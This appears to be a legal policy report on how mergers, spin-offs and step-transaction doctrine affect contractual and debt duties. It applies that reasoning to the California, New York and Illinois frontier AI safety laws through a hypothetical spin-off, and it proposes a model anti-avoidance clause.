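The form of a merger can also decide whether it breaches a contract. In 2007 the drug company Roche bought BioVeris, which owned patents on a light-based method of testing samples. As in the first step of the acquisitions that the IRS ruled on, a new subsidiary of Roche merged into BioVeris, which survived under Roche's ownership. Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Reverse Triangular Mergers Do Not Trigger ‘Assignment’* describes this structure, a reverse triangular merger, as very common.

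Meso Scale, which claimed rights in the same technology, had signed agreements with Roche and others in 2003. One clause barred the parties from assigning their rights without consent, whether "by operation of law or otherwise". A contract passes by operation of law when, for instance, the company that signed it merges into another company, which takes its place in the contract. Meso Scale had not consented to the 2007 merger, and it sued in 2010.

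The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, at first let the claim go ahead. According to Hunton (2013), a law firm, the judge noted in 2011 that Meso Scale's claim differed from one about an ordinary share purchase because it alleged that BioVeris had been "gutted and converted into a shell company". In February 2013 he ruled for Roche because BioVeris had owned its rights before the merger and still owned them afterward, so it had assigned nothing. BakerHostetler, another firm, notes that deal lawyers had long assumed that such a merger works much like a purchase of shares, and the ruling matched that assumption. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the final judgment in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (2015), but it relied on a 2014 opinion rather than the 2013 ruling.

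The clause protected Meso Scale from dealing with a different company, but not from a new owner of the same company. Morgan Lewis advises drafters that the decision shows the limits of such clauses. A clause requiring consent to a change of control would have better protected Meso Scale against a new owner.

Under the ruling, BioVeris kept its contractual duties as well as its rights. But a promise is worth less if a new owner can move the staff and equipment elsewhere while the promise stays with the original company. Meso Scale alleged something like this, but the court still held that the merger was not an assignment.

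### Selling a company in pieces

Large companies often borrow by issuing bonds under a contract called an indenture, which a trustee, usually a bank, enforces for the bondholders. Nearly all indentures contain a successor obligor clause, which lets a company pass its bond debt to a buyer of "all or substantially all" of its assets. If the company disposes of its assets without passing on the debt, it has to pay off the bonds. The usual wording leaves open what happens when a company sells its assets to several buyers.

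UV Industries did this in 1979. Its largest business, Federal Pacific Electric, had earned 81 percent of UV's operating profits the year before and made up 44 percent of UV's assets by book value, the value in the company's accounts. On March 26 the shareholders approved the sale of Federal and a plan to sell everything else within twelve months. UV sold Federal three days later for $345 million, and most of its oil and gas properties by October for $135 million. In November Sharon Steel bought the remaining assets, which were a brass business, some mines and $322 million in cash or the equivalent, and agreed to take over UV's debts. The debts were attractive because they carried interest of between 5⅜ and 9¼ percent, which was low for late 1979.

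Sharon argued that it had bought "all" of UV's assets because it had bought everything UV owned that day. Judge Winter (1982), in *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A*, answered that this literal reading was self-defeating. If the proceeds of earlier sales counted as assets, so did the money Sharon had just paid, and UV had not parted with all its assets.

Winter looked instead at the clause's purpose. Companies want to be free to sell or merge, and lenders want the assets they relied on to stay with the debt. On Sharon's reading, a company could sell its best businesses, pay the money to its shareholders, and leave the bonds with whoever bought the remainder. Winter therefore held that, in a liquidation, a buyer can take over the debt only if it receives substantially all of the assets the company had when it settled on the plan. Sharon had received only 51 percent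 of them by book value, and the businesses it bought had earned 13 percent of the operating profits. UV had to pay off the bonds, including the premium for early repayment.

Bondholders of Liberty Media, led by John Malone, tried to use this reasoning in 2010. Liberty's own history shows how easily a business can leave a group and return. The cable operator TCI separated Liberty in 1991 under threat of federal regulation, with Malone as chairman of both companies. TCI took Liberty back by merger after talks with a possible buyer, Bell Atlantic, began in 1994. Nobody in the bond case challenged the separation or the merger.

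The bondholders objected to what Liberty did after it became independent again. From 2004 to 2009 it distributed three large groups of assets to its shareholders: its international cable business (19 percent of its book assets as of March 2004), its stake in the Discovery channel (10 percent) and its stake in the satellite broadcaster DirecTV (23 percent). In June 2010 it proposed a fourth distribution, of businesses worth another 15 percent. The fourth alone was plainly not "substantially all" of Liberty's assets, but the four together came to about two-thirds. Looking at the whole plan would therefore make the share that had left the company larger, whereas in UV's case it had made the buyer's share smaller.

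In *Liberty Media Corporation v. The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2011) applied the three tests from tax law and found that the distributions met none of them. The bondholders' best evidence concerned the end result. Malone had called the first spin-off "the first shoe to drop", and Liberty had told its shareholders about a strategy of "disaggregating businesses". But Laster found that Liberty had usually tried something else first. It gave up its international cable business when expansion proved to require enormous borrowing. It distributed its Discovery shares after its partners refused to let it take control or sell. It gave up DirecTV when it could not finance a purchase of the whole company during the financial crisis.

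Timing and motive also separated Liberty from UV. UV had sold everything in eight months, while Liberty's distributions were spread over seven years. Most of Liberty's bonds were not due until 2023 or later, so the company had no pressing reason to move assets away from its bondholders. It was also keeping the shopping channel QVC, its main source of cash, whereas UV was going out of business.

Laster did not have to decide whether two-thirds would have been enough. Delaware judges have read "substantially all" in the corporate statute as "essentially everything", so the bondholders might have lost even if he had combined the distributions.

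The decision depends on the distinction between a plan and a policy. Laster's finding is reasonable on this evidence, especially because he made Liberty prove its case. But a company with a standing policy of giving away whatever it can't control could part with most of its assets without having a plan to do so. The distinction also favors a company that makes each decision late and writes little down.

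Justice Holland (2011), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Co. v. Liberty Media Corp.*, affirmed the result but relied only on *Sharon Steel*. New York law governed the bonds, and he left open whether New York would adopt the tax tests for this purpose. Liberty's indenture, unlike UV's, mentioned a "series of transactions", which the trustee said gave the bondholders wider protection. Holland read the phrase as merely confirming the rule in *Sharon Steel*. He pointed out that a stricter model clause, available since 1965, required a company to consider each substantial disposal together with all earlier ones. Liberty's indenture did not include that clause, and the court would not add it.

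### When Delaware courts combine steps

A few weeks after that decision, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2011), in *Coughlan v. NXP B.V.*, did treat two steps as one. In January 2008 the Dutch chip maker NXP had bought GloNav, a developer of GPS chips, for $85 million, plus up to $25 million if the business met certain targets. Under the contract, if NXP then sold the business to an outsider, the remaining payments to GloNav's former shareholders would fall due at once, unless GloNav was only part of a larger sale and the buyer took over NXP's obligations. Transfers to NXP's own subsidiaries did not trigger these terms.

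Later that year NXP put its wireless businesses into a joint venture with another chip maker, STMicroelectronics. It first moved GloNav into a new subsidiary and then transferred that subsidiary's shares to the joint venture. NXP argued that neither step triggered the clause, because the first transfer stayed within its own group and the second was a sale of the new subsidiary's shares, not of GloNav's shares or assets.

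Glasscock found that the steps met all three tests. One agreement required both steps, and NXP had created the subsidiary only to form the joint venture. NXP's lawyer argued that a clause so easy to avoid was still "better protection than no protection". Glasscock called such protection "purely illusory" and refused to read the contract that way. He added that even without the tax doctrine, he would have combined the steps on general principles of fairness.

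The former shareholders still lost. The joint venture had taken over the duty to support GloNav's work, and NXP kept making the payments as they came due. Glasscock held that this satisfied the contract, so the last $5 million did not fall due early.

*Delaware's Next Step* (2012), by the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, says the doctrine had played little part in the state's law and had only recently emerged as a tool for interpreting contracts. In 1999 the Court of Chancery combined a spin-off with a later merger to decide what some warrant holders were owed. A 2007 case concerned a partnership agreement. Glasscock treated these as cases about carrying out the parties' agreement, and wrote that a court should not apply the doctrine if doing so would contradict their intent.

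This helps to explain why *Coughlan* and *Hariton* are compatible, although both involved steps under a single agreement. GloNav's shareholders had a contract that protected them against a particular outcome, so NXP's route to that outcome mattered little. Hariton wanted a right that the legislature had attached to only one of the two routes.

Courts outside Delaware have sometimes been stricter about when steps can be combined. Laster discussed a federal case from Connecticut in which the board of Dexter, a chemical company, approved the sale of two of its businesses in June 2000. Less than a week later, another company offered to merge with what would remain. A hostile bidder argued that the steps, taken together, required a shareholder vote on one of the sales. The court refused to combine them, partly because that sale had independent economic significance and a valid business purpose.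 Laster thought this approach was too narrow and hard to reconcile with *Sharon Steel*, since UV had not found all its buyers when it adopted its plan either. He suspected that the bidder's motives had influenced the judge, because the bidder was offering $45 a share against the other company's $62.50.

### Predictability and its cost to outsiders

Winter argued that courts should read standard clauses the same way everywhere because investors can adjust to a fixed meaning, even a mistaken one, while lasting doubt makes every bond riskier and borrowing more expensive. Experienced parties may also have been paid to give up a protection. If bondholders accepted a weak clause in return for a higher interest rate, a court that later strengthened the clause would give them protection they had not paid for.

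These arguments are much weaker for people outside the contract. Someone who lives near a polluted site cannot bargain for a stricter clause or a higher interest rate. The cleanup claims in *Tronox* depended on fraudulent-transfer law. Winter also thought shareholders' self-interest gave lenders some protection, because shareholders would not want their company to merge with a business close to insolvency. Shareholders have less reason to preserve a duty to the public, and they may profit when it ends.

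Defenders of form can reply that protecting outsiders is the legislature's job, and that it can attach a duty to every way a company might structure a transaction. This division of labor is fair, but it requires legislators to foresee those structures.

A drafter who wants a duty to survive a reorganization should therefore not expect a court to fill the gaps. A ban on assigning the duty does not cover a change of ownership. The words "series of transactions" may cover only steps that are part of a plan. For earlier transfers to count without proof of a plan, the drafter has to say so and give a date from which to measure them. A court may still refuse to let a company make an existing protection meaningless, as the court did in Glasscock, but only if that protection was written in the first place.

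## Whom AI safety laws bind, and how staged restructuring could release them

Three states have enacted laws regulating the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect at the start of 2026. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's memo *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states.

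None of the laws has a rule for treating separate corporate steps as one, so whether a reorganization ends a duty depends on how the definitions apply to each company on each date. The wording of those definitions is settled, but some of it is still open to interpretation, and no court can yet have applied the New York or Illinois version.

### Who counts as a developer

The laws cover foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

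California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. Owning such a model, selling it or running it for customers is not enough. Illinois uses the present tense and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," such a model. A company that finished training last year would have only a weak argument that it no longer fits the Illinois description, because Illinois also requires frontier developers to report accidents involving their models, and most of those would happen after training has ended.

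All three laws treat a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This test ignores a company's cash and training spending, so a company that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing is not large. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the definition covers "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a convenient stand-in for resources, but it can miss a new company with a rich founder or former parent.

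All three laws use "affiliate" much as the securities regulator's glossary does, but none defines "control." A court could adopt that regulator's broad test, which includes control by contract, or a numerical one.

### What only large developers owe

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a listed behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

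| Duty | Who owes it | Differences among the states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions) | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
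| Protect employees who report dangers | Every frontier developer | California and Illinois only |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | From 2028 in Illinois |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large ones only | Machine-readable in Illinois |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large ones only | Normally every three months |
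| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large ones only | New York and Illinois only |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large ones only | Illinois only, from 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states.

New York's main penalty section and its counterparts in Illinois and California apply only to large frontier developers. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same limits, and California's section, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces, allows up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that releases a frontier model without a transparency report therefore breaks the law, but the attorney general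 cannot fine it under these sections. Some other law might still apply, and in California an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size.

A company that stops being large thus loses its heavier duties and also the main penalties that enforce its lighter ones.

### Alder and Birch

Alder, a hypothetical listed company, earns $20 billion a year, mostly from business software. No shareholder has more than 4 percent of the votes. In 2027 its AI unit trained and released a frontier model, so at the start of 2028 Alder is a large frontier developer in all three states.

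On March 1, 2028, Alder moves the unit's researchers, code and chips, along with $3 billion in cash, into a new company, Birch. Alder distributes Birch's shares to its own shareholders and keeps the 2027 model. The two companies share no directors, and no contract lets either direct the other. Birch has no revenue.

Birch starts training a new model on January 10, 2029, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model on October 1 and earns $200 million from it by the end of the year. On March 1, 2030, Birch merges into Alder, and its researchers return to their old employer.

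The table assumes that only a company's current affiliates count toward the revenue test.

| Date | Event | What Alder owes | What Birch owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Alder is selling its 2027 model | All the duties of a large frontier developer | Birch does not exist yet |
| March 1, 2028 | Spin-off | The same duties, for the 2027 model | Nothing, because it has not begun to train a model |
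| January 10, 2029 | Birch starts training | No change | Incident reports, truthful statements about risk, and employee protections in California and Illinois |
| October 1, 2029 | Birch releases its model | No change | The basic transparency report as well |
| March 1, 2030 | Merger | All continuing duties, for both models | Birch no longer exists |

Most of this follows from the text. Alder "has trained" a frontier model, so in California and New York the spin-off does not release it from its duties for that model. In 2029 Birch is a frontier developer that had no revenue the year before, so even if it earned $5 billion between October and December, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2030.

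The last row depends on interpretation. A large developer's framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and a model that Alder owns and sells after the merger is most naturally read as one of Alder's. Alder must also renew its disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, because a frontier model has changed owners.

### Duties that the merger does not bring back

From March 2030 Alder has to manage the risks of Birch's model, but several duties applied only before or at the model's release. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model. Birch did not have to publish any, and Alder will have to only if it deploys a substantially modified version. Alder could keep selling the same version for years without publishing them.

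The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Nobody was legally required to do this review in September 2029, and a framework that Alder extends to the model in 2030 can't change the release decision. The state also received no summaries of the risks from Birch's own use of the model before release, and no Illinois auditor checked Birch's work that year.

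The merger does not pass these duties on to Alder either, because Birch never had them. If the model could help someone make a weapon, customers had access to it for five months before any of the heavier duties applied.

Birch might have done all of this voluntarily, as the major developers did before SB 53. But the rule against misleading statements about following a framework applies only to large developers, so Birch would face less legal risk if it published a framework and then ignored it.

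Alder would be unlikely to split itself in two just to avoid these laws, because lawyers and bankers for a spin-off of this size would cost far more than a few fines of $1 million to $3 million. More realistically, a company would already have some reason to separate its AI unit and would find that the separation also lightened its duties. A test that covers only transactions with no purpose other than avoiding the laws would miss this case.

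### Which year's affiliates count

Under the revenue test, a developer is large if it and "its affiliates" had enough revenue "in the preceding calendar year", but the laws do not specify when a company must have been an affiliate for its revenue to count.

On one reading, a regulator adds up what the developer's current affiliates earned last year. Birch has no affiliates in 2029, so its figure is zero. On the other reading, the regulator counts the companies that were affiliates last year. Alder controlled Birch until March 1, 2028, and earned about $3.3 billion in January and February of that year, so Birch would be large throughout 2029.

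The first reading fits the grammar better, because the definition of an affiliate uses the present tense to describe who controls whom. It also works better for acquisitions. Suppose Alder bought Birch in March 2030 and kept it as a subsidiary instead of merging with it. Birch would become large immediately on the first reading, but on the second it would have no affiliates to count from 2029 and would stay small until January 2031.

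The second reading works better for spin-offs, but a patient company could still avoid it. If Alder had completed the spin-off in December 2027, the two companies would not have been affiliates at any time in 2028, and Birch would be small in 2029 under either reading.

### A shareholder who controls both companies

The result changes if one person controls Alder, such as a founder with 60 percent of the votes. The spin-off gives her 60 percent of Birch as well, so the two companies are under common control and Alder's $20 billion counts toward Birch's revenue. Birch is then a large frontier developer from the day it starts training. It must file in New York and Illinois, adopt a framework and publish its risk assessments with the model. This result is close to settled, because 60 percent of the votes is control under any ordinary test.

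She could not change this by holding her shares through a trust or a chain of companies she controls, because the definition of an affiliate covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

If she held 35 percent of the votes, the answer would depend on which test of control a court chose. In practice, she might pick the directors of both companies because few other shareholders vote. The Canadian judges in *Deans Knight* did not treat a 35 percent stake as decisive, but they could rely on a general anti-avoidance rule, which the three state laws lack.

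In the original example, the same people own both companies on the day of the spin-off. A regulator could call that common control, but thousands of investors who don't coordinate do not direct either company, and their holdings in the two will diverge as they trade. Contracts between the companies would be better evidence of control. If Alder kept an option to buy Birch back at a fixed price and a veto over its budget, a court using the broad test could find that Alder still controlled Birch.

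### Selling or dividing a model

Suppose that, instead of merging, Birch sells its model's weights in March 2030 to Cedar, an unrelated software company with $5 billion in revenue. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Because Cedar has never trained a model, it is not a frontier developer in any of the three states and owes none of these duties, regardless of its revenue or how many people use the model.

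The sale does trigger one duty for the seller. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so handing over the weights counts as deployment. If Birch had not released the model before, it would have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale. A large developer would also have to include its risk summaries in the report.

After the sale, it is unclear who must report incidents. Birch still "has trained" a frontier model, but its duty is to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and it no longer owns this one. Birch may also be unable to learn what happens on Cedar's computers. If Birch distributes the proceeds to its shareholders and dissolves, there may be nobody left with a duty to report.

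Cedar might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the model, but the definitions support two readings. The computing behind a frontier model includes the original training run, which suggests that Cedar has trained a frontier model even if it only lightly fine-tunes Birch's. But California and New York also require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that only Cedar's own computing counts. The narrower reading is more sensible for ordinary users, because under the broader one a hospital that slightly adjusted a frontier model to read its records would become a frontier developer.

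The narrower reading would also let two companies divide a training run. Alder could use 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a base model before the spin-off, and Birch could add 0.6 × 10^26 afterward. The finished model would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, well over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company would have exceeded the threshold on its own.

### Existing wording that could help

A regulator's most promising argument is that the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" include any "group of persons acting in concert". If Alder and Birch acted in concert, they could together count as one person that trained the new model and has more than $20 billion in revenue. The same argument would also cover the divided training run.

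The laws don't define "acting in concert", and the phrase comes at the end of a list of organizations, such as partnerships, joint ventures and committees. A court might limit it to groups that resemble an organization, and would probably also require some agreement. If the directors of both companies had agreed in 2028 that Birch would return after releasing its model, the companies would have had a common plan throughout 2029. If the subject first came up in 2030, a court would have difficulty finding that they acted in concert while Birch was training. Read this way, the phrase would work much like the stricter step-transaction tests.

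SB 53 does not define "person", but its last part instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which would support a practical reading of some words. For example, if Alder had designed the new model, gathered its data and scheduled the run before the spin-off, a court could find that Alder "initiated the training". A liberal reading has much less effect on a figure like $500 million or a period like the preceding calendar year.

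New York's disclosure statement could reveal some reorganizations. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration. A large developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of its frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. In the main example, the state would learn of the merger from a renewed statement. The spin-off would not count as a transfer of a model, because Alder kept the old model and the new one did not exist yet.

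If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must also name everyone who held 5 percent or more during the previous five years. If Birch were private and large, it would have to name Alder. A publicly traded company lists only current holders of 50 percent or more. A developer that is not large files nothing, so the requirement does not cover companies that a spin-off has taken below the threshold. Illinois has nearly the same provisions, with annual renewal.

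A separate clause imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing. Despite its broad wording, the clause probably doesn't cover Cedar, because only large frontier developers have to file and the laws never define a large frontier model. The wording looks more like a drafting slip than a deliberate attempt to extend the penalty to others.

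New York's rulemaking power is more useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as broad. The office that administers the law can adopt rules to implement it and can consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could probably define control, choose the date for identifying affiliates, and explain when companies act in concert. It might also require frontier developers of any size to report a recent separation from a larger company, since the clause on further reporting is not limited to large developers. It could not replace the $500 million threshold, because the legislature wrote that into the statute.

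California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It can approve equivalent federal reporting rules, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### New York's dropped rule on transfers

An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953-B, dealt directly with the sale of a model. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the bill's duties.

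Under that rule, Cedar would have been responsible for Birch's model after an outright sale. If Birch had kept a license to use the model, the duties would have stayed with Birch. This division is reasonable when both companies are solvent, but a seller could keep a minor right, and the duties with it, then pay out its cash and no longer be able to perform them. The rule also covered only transfers of models, so it would not have applied to the spin-off, which took place before Birch's model existed.

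Another part of the bill would have bound Birch anyway. It defined a large developer, regardless of revenue or affiliates, as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. If Birch's training run cost more than that, Birch would have had to publish a safety protocol before releasing the model. The bill would also have barred Birch from releasing the model if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined in terms of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

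Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, which Davis Polk says brought it closer to California's law. The amendments, signed in March 2026, replaced the whole article with a new one that omits the rule on transfers and uses the revenue test instead of the spending test.

A buyer in Cedar's position could argue that the legislature chose to remove its rule on transfers, so a court should not restore it by interpretation. The argument has some weight, but the legislature replaced the whole text at once to match California, and nothing in the new text suggests that anyone rejected the transfer rule on its merits.

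### California's vetoed clause on corporate structures

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closer to an anti-avoidance rule. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Section 22606(c)(2) would have directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed. This would have applied only if the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure obstructed efforts to recover penalties or damages or to obtain an injunction.

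The clause would have worked well against a parent that trained its models in a subsidiary with no money. It fits Alder and Birch less well because they are not affiliates in 2029, although a court might have found it enough that they were affiliates when they planned the separation. Alder could also say it had a sound commercial reason for the spin-off, which would make it hard to show that the companies acted unreasonably as well as purposely.

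A larger limit is that the clause concerned who pays for a violation, not who owes a duty. If SB 53 had contained the same words, Birch would still have broken no law by releasing its model without a framework or risk summaries, so Alder would have had no liability to share. SB 1047's duties would have applied to Birch even without the clause because, like those in the first New York bill, they depended on the size and cost of the training run. The second condition would probably have failed too, as long as Birch still had enough of its $3 billion to pay any penalty.

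## A rule that combines steps for AI safety obligations

No published proposal appears to apply the step-transaction doctrine to AI safety laws. A legislature that wanted such a rule would have to build it from the tax, pension and merger rules. The version here is this report's own analysis, and no legislature has considered it.

### Which duties and steps to cover

The rule should protect only duties that a statute already imposes on large frontier developers, such as publishing and following a safety framework. Companies also make many looser statements about safety, but a court would struggle to tell which ones a company meant to keep after a reorganization.

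The rule should apply when a duty ends, shrinks or starts later than it otherwise would. A clause about "escaping" an obligation might not cover Birch, which never lost a duty because the heavier ones did not yet apply to it.

If the rule listed forbidden deals, planners could switch to a deal that isn't on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* points out that minority stakes, exclusive licenses and commitments of computing power can give a company much of what it would get from an acquisition, without any duty to notify the merger authorities. The rule should therefore cover any transfer of researchers, chips, code or model weights, however it is made.

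A rule that combines steps should apply only when the developer itself transfers something. AI researchers often resign to start their own companies. If each new company had to count the old employer's revenue as its own, the rule would burden the small developers that California's legislature wanted to spare.

### Purpose and proof

The tax tests depend on how closely one step is connected to another. For Alder and Birch, the connection between the spin-off and the later merger is a slightly odd thing to look for, because the merger did no harm. The harm came earlier, when customers got a powerful model without any published assessment of its catastrophic risks, and it would have been the same if Birch had stayed independent. It would be better to ask whether the companies arranged their steps to avoid a safety obligation. A later reunion is useful evidence that they did.

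If avoidance had to be the sole purpose, Alder would need only one commercial reason to escape the rule, and every large company has one. If avoidance only had to be one purpose among several, the rule might cover almost any spin-off, since a competent board will have read a memo about the effect on the company's regulatory duties. In *Santa Fe*, Posner read "a principal purpose" as a standard between these two, which is met if the company would not have taken the step, in that form, without the wish to avoid the duty.

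The question should also cover timing. Alder may have had good reasons to separate its AI unit but no good explanation for doing so before the unit trained its next model rather than after. The rule must also exclude avoiding a safety obligation from its definition of business purpose, because the tax definition would include it.

If the companies reunite soon after separating, they should bear the burden of proof, because they have the records. New York's law already requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. A similar duty to keep board papers about a separation would make the presumption against them fairer to honest companies and harder for others to rebut.

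### Notice, safe harbors and remedy

The rule needs two notices. The first is due before the separation, to inform the regulator that the new company exists. The second is due before the new company first releases a frontier model, to give the regulator a chance to act while its decision can still have an effect.

The most useful safe harbor would protect a new company that keeps meeting the duties of a large developer. Nobody would then need to ask why it separated. Another could cover separations that a court or regulator orders, since the company didn't choose them. A safe harbor for companies that want investors to see a more focused business would be too generous, because Kerr-McGee had that reason too.

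Under New York's law, the office that administers it can impose the smaller filing penalties after a hearing, but the attorney general must go to court for larger penalties, and private citizens cannot sue. A rule about purpose fits this division of enforcement fairly well, because the office could publish guidance and answer questions in advance, and a judge would decide disputed cases.

The pension cases show the risk of a remedy that disregards a transaction. In *Sun Capital*, doing so left nothing to which liability could attach. The rule should instead specify what the companies must count. If Birch has to add Alder's revenue to its own, it is a large frontier developer, and no court has to undo the spin-off or imagine a training run that never took place.

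### A model clause

> 1. This section applies when a large frontier developer transfers any part of the business that builds or runs its frontier models, in one or more steps, and a safety obligation would end, shrink or start later as a result.
> 2. If avoiding, reducing or delaying a safety obligation was a principal purpose of any step, or of its form or timing, each company must count the other's revenue, and the other's computing on the same model, as its own. Such a purpose is not a business purpose.
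> 3. A court must presume that purpose if the companies reunite within two years of the transfer. They reunite when one gains control of the other, or when one gains use of the other's models and hires most of the people who built them. The companies may rebut the presumption by showing that they would have taken the same steps, in the same form and at the same time, if no safety obligation had been at stake.
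> 4. The companies must notify the regulator 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient must notify it again 60 days before first releasing a frontier model.
> 5. Paragraph 2 does not apply while the recipient meets every obligation of a large frontier developer, or if a court or regulator ordered the transfer.
> 6. At the attorney general's request, a court may order either company to perform a safety obligation, and may delay a model's release until the company does.

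### Alder and Birch under four tests

The facts fit at least two versions of what the directors were thinking. In the first, they agree informally in January 2028 that Birch will return after it has released its model, and a memo gives the lighter duties as the reason for waiting. In the second, nobody considers a return until early 2030, when Birch is running short of money.

| Test | Return planned in 2028 | Return first considered in 2030 | How a patient planner could avoid it |
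|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Steps stay separate, because nobody signed anything | Separate | Sign nothing until 2030 |
| Mutual interdependence | Separate, because Birch was a working business in its own right | Separate | Give Birch customers and enough cash |
| End result | Combined | Separate | Leave the return undecided, or at least unwritten |
| Principal purpose, with a presumption for two years after the spin-off | Duties apply, because the memo proves the purpose | Duties do not apply | Write no memo and wait two years |

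The first two tests fail even against directors who planned every step. The end-result test and the purpose rule both work when there is a memo. The presumption is meant for cases without one, but it does not apply here because the companies merged the day after the two-year period ended. Alder spun off Birch on March 1, 2028, so the period, counted as under section 355(e), ended on February 28, 2030.

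A longer window would only move the deadline. The problem is that the window opens at the spin-off, so a new company uses up part of it training a model. Birch took nineteen months to release its model, which left only five months of the window.

Paragraph 3 would work better if the two years ran from the recipient's latest release of a frontier model. The period would then last until the end of September 2031, well after the merger. The companies would also gain less by waiting. Birch earned $200 million in its first three months of sales, or nearly $800 million a year at that pace, so its own revenue would make it a large developer at the start of 2031. Under this change, the directors in the unplanned version would have to prove their innocence, but minutes showing that Birch had first looked for other investors would probably be enough.

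The presumption still has a serious defect because it arises only when the companies reunite, five months after customers got the model. In September 2029, a regulator without the memo would have had no basis for acting.

A variant could avoid this by dropping purpose and replacing paragraphs 2 and 3 with a carry-over rule: *for three years after the transfer, the recipient must count the transferor's revenue for the calendar year before the transfer*. Alder's 2027 revenue of $20 billion would then make Birch a large developer from its first day of training, in both versions and whether or not it ever returned. To avoid the rule, Birch would have to wait until March 2031 to start training, leaving its researchers and chips partly idle in a field where models go out of date within months.

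The carry-over rule also applies to companies that aren't trying to avoid any obligations. But it has no effect on a recipient unless the recipient trains a frontier model, and a company that can pay for more than 10^26 computing operations is rarely short of money, even if it has little revenue.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

Real deals are a better test of whether the clause would apply to companies that have done nothing wrong. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus for its share offering, reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, maker of the Grok models, acquired the social network X effective March 28, 2025. It also reports that SpaceX, the rocket company, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026.

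The known reasons for the second merger are commercial. DW (2026) reported that Musk wanted to build data centers in space. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the deal, who said that a two-step merger through two Nevada companies avoided immediate repayment of that debt. The structure also let xAI's shareholders defer tax and kept xAI's legal liabilities separate from SpaceX.

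The step-transaction doctrine probably helped in SpaceX's acquisition of xAI. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) infers from Nevada filings that the deal followed the IRS's 2001 ruling on two-step acquisitions and ended with xAI's holding company merging into a new limited liability company (LLC) under SpaceX. As in that ruling, treating the two mergers as one would loosen the limits on cash, which mattered because some xAI employees took cash for their shares. The prospectus is consistent with this account because it describes xAI's holding company as a corporation before the merger and an LLC afterward.

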